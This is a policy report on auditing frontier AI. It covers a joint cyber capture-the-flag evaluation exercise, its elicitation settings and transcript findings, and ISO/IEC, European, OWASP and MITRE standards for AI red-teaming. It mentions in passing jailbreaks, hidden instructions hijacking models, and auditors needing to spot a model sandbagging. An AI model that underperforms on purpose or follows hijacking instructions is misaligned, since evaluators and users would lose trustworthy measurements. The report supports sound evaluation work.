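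AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The tests used two sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. In the baseline runs, each agent had ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running system commands and Python programs. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

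| Setting | Variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Intercode or Cybench | By far the largest effect on success |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million or 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
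| Prompt | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Command tools or Python tool removed | No significant effect, but far more tokens used |

To separate these effects, the testers fitted a statistical model to all the results. It grouped tasks within benchmarks, so that a setting wouldn't appear to lower success rates just because the testers had tried it on harder tasks. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any other factor. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded on 67.5 per cent of its attempts at Intercode and 10.5 per cent at Cybench. A success rate for hacking tasks in an audit report would therefore mean very little without the name of the benchmark.

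The paper's detailed analysis consistently shows that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, although the closing summary swaps the two models. At higher temperatures, Model E tried a greater variety of actions but solved fewer tasks. Other settings may also explain the difference between the models, because Model F's configuration already excluded unlikely words and Model E's did not. An auditor therefore can't assume that settings which suit one model will suit another. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks before the full test.

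#### Average scores and repeated attempts

Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed them on others, and Model F did the same on 45. The average success rate is a reasonable measure of reliability, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider reporting the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*.

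For a defender, the better measure depends on the attack. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as their budget allows, but one inside a company's network may get caught after the first clumsy attempt, so the average matters more in that case.

#### What the transcripts revealed

Both models scored poorly on Cybench, but the records of their runs showed that they failed in different ways. Model E tended to get stuck. In 29 per cent of its runs it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12 per cent for Model F. It ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because it used the extra tokens unproductively. Model F was more likely to give up, which it did in about 40 per cent of its failed baseline runs.

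These differences matter for elicitation. A better prompt might get Model F to continue, but Model E already kept going and needed a way to break out of its loops. An evaluator who saw only the scores would not know which improvement to try, and might wrongly conclude that neither model could do better.

Reading the transcripts also uncovered mistakes in the tests. One task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that a person could open in an ordinary browser but the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's.

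Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the faults may not have caused all these failures. But an automated scan flagged missing internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 harder Intercode tasks and very few of the easier ones. Some tasks may therefore have been "hard" mainly because the agents couldn't get online. The same could happen under the internet restrictions that AISI introduced after its July incident.

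One of the exercise's three recommendations was to check that agents have what they need to complete every task. AISI helped write that advice, but six months later, in the tests that led to its July incident, a mistake in a prompt made one of its own challenges appear unsolvable. Publishing good practice is therefore not enough to ensure that evaluators follow it, and an auditor would have to check that they do.

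The exercise covered only two models, both open, and two alternative prompts. Even with ten attempts per task, many of the margins of error were wide. Language models did part of the transcript analysis and will have missed some problems and flagged others that did not exist. Such judgements can be unreliable. On the French tasks in the strand on fraud and leaks, two judging models reached different verdicts from human reviewers in 10 and 14 per cent of the fraud cases, and in 20 and 34 per cent of the cases involving sensitive information.

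### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write AI standards, drawing on experts from national standards bodies. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Together, they cover all three subjects that a standard can address.

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to set policies, assess the risks and effects of its AI, assign responsibilities and keep improving its procedures. An outside firm can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, but the certificate is not a rating of its models.

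ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for how firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates conduct audits and for the competence of their auditors. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it, which provides some oversight of the auditors. But the standard covers competence in auditing management systems, which is different from being able to find a jailbreak or recognise that a model is sandbagging, so most 42001 auditors could not do AISI's work.

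The 42119 series covers testing. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) calls it a "groundbreaking" complement to 42001. SGS sells testing and certification, so it benefits if companies agree. Most of the relevant parts are unfinished:

| Part | Subject | Listed stage |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published, November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft technical specification |
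| 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Approved project, begun April 2025 |
| 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text from prompts | Working draft |

Part 2 explains how to apply an existing series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. ISO (2025) describes its approach as risk-based, meaning that testers first identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose suitable tests. The document costs 159 Swiss francs, which is little for a developer, but members of the public also have to pay it to find out what a company's claim to follow the document means.

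Part 3, which the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* lists as a draft, covers checking whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. Part 7 is devoted to red-teaming. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists the planned contents as definitions, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. It puts the project at stage 20.00, when ISO registers new work. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from Germany's standards body, DIN, also lists the project as an approved work item, with a joint group from the ISO/IEC committees on AI and on software engineering responsible for it.

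Part 7 will offer "technology-agnostic guidance", so it will probably help organisations plan a red-team exercise but not specify how many hours testers should search for a jailbreak, or what a developer should do if they find one. Both questions were central to the tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Part 8 is narrower and may give more detail. According to ISO, it will build on Part 7, cover the use of red-teaming to assess quality and safety, and explain how to interpret and document the results.

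All four are technical specifications, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or experts can't yet agree on a full international standard. ISO can publish and revise them sooner than a full standard, which suits AI.

### European standards

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. Its 13 principles set baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal. They address threats such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions that hijack a model, but they don't cover how well a model can hack. The standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act.

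The European Commission has asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that can create such a presumption. A standard does so once the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's original request, from 2023, concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. It covered subjects including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

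prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these drafts to reach public consultation, in October 2025. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it has the same limitation as 42001. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk needs to know how to test for dangerous abilities, and standards for recruitment software are unlikely to help much with that. For now, the EU's Code of Practice is a better guide.

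### OWASP and MITRE

Practitioners have also written guides. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a red-teaming guide for generative AI in January 2025. The guide advises testers to examine the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure it runs on and the system's behaviour in use.

The non-profit MITRE publishes two free frameworks, ATLAS and ATT&CK. ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and ATT&CK does the same for ordinary computer networks. A tester would use ATLAS to describe how someone hijacked an AI agent, and ATT&CK to describe what a hacking agent did inside a company's network.

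If two auditors use the same catalogue, readers can tell whether they looked for the same kinds of attack, but not whether one looked much harder than the other. None of these guides certifies a product or an auditor, so a claim that a model was "tested against ATLAS" describes the test's coverage and doesn't mean the model passed.

### Whether to write standards now or wait

Standards bodies need to hurry mainly because companies are already hiring auditors. The six signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire theirs, and without agreed methods each auditor will choose its own. Customers would then be unable to compare the reports, and a company could pick the auditor with the easiest test. A NIST report on AI standards lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standardisation. Auditors also take time to train, and training them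 is harder without agreement on what they should know.

The case for waiting is that an early standard could be obsolete before anyone uses it. The joint exercise found that doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens made almost no difference. In May 2026, four months after the paper appeared, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved an additional long task on every attempt once AISI removed the same limit. Auditors following a standard that set the limit at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the newer model. Seah and colleagues foresaw this problem and advised testers to choose the limit based on a comparable model's performance, which is a better rule than any fixed number.

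International standards are particularly slow to develop. ISO's red-teaming project began in April 2025. If cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they would have grown about nineteenfold in the 20 months since the project began. An outdated test can be worse than none, because a company that passes it can advertise the result. A test also becomes harder to replace once a law or contract refers to it.

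Slow-moving standards should leave out specific tasks, token limits and pass marks, which bodies such as AISI and CAISI can update as models improve. Standards can instead set rules for what a report must contain, since these will last much longer. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the audit's scope and assurance level. Auditors could also state which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had, the margin of error and how many transcripts a person read. Seah and colleagues already recommend always reporting the number of samples and the confidence intervals.

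Requirements for auditors' independence and basic competence should also go out of date slowly, though auditors of frontier AI would need regular retraining. ISO/IEC 42006 offers a model for accrediting auditors, but somebody would have to add practical tests of their skill at evaluating AI.

It is still uncertain how much these standards would improve safety. The NIST report only sketches a way to find out whether an AI standard achieves goals such as reducing harm and encouraging innovation. A modest first experiment would give several audit teams the same model and the same claims to check, with and without a common standard. If the standard didn't bring their conclusions closer together, it would not have made their reports comparable. Even if it did, the teams might all be making the same mistake, so the organisers should include flaws they already know about and count how many each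 team finds.
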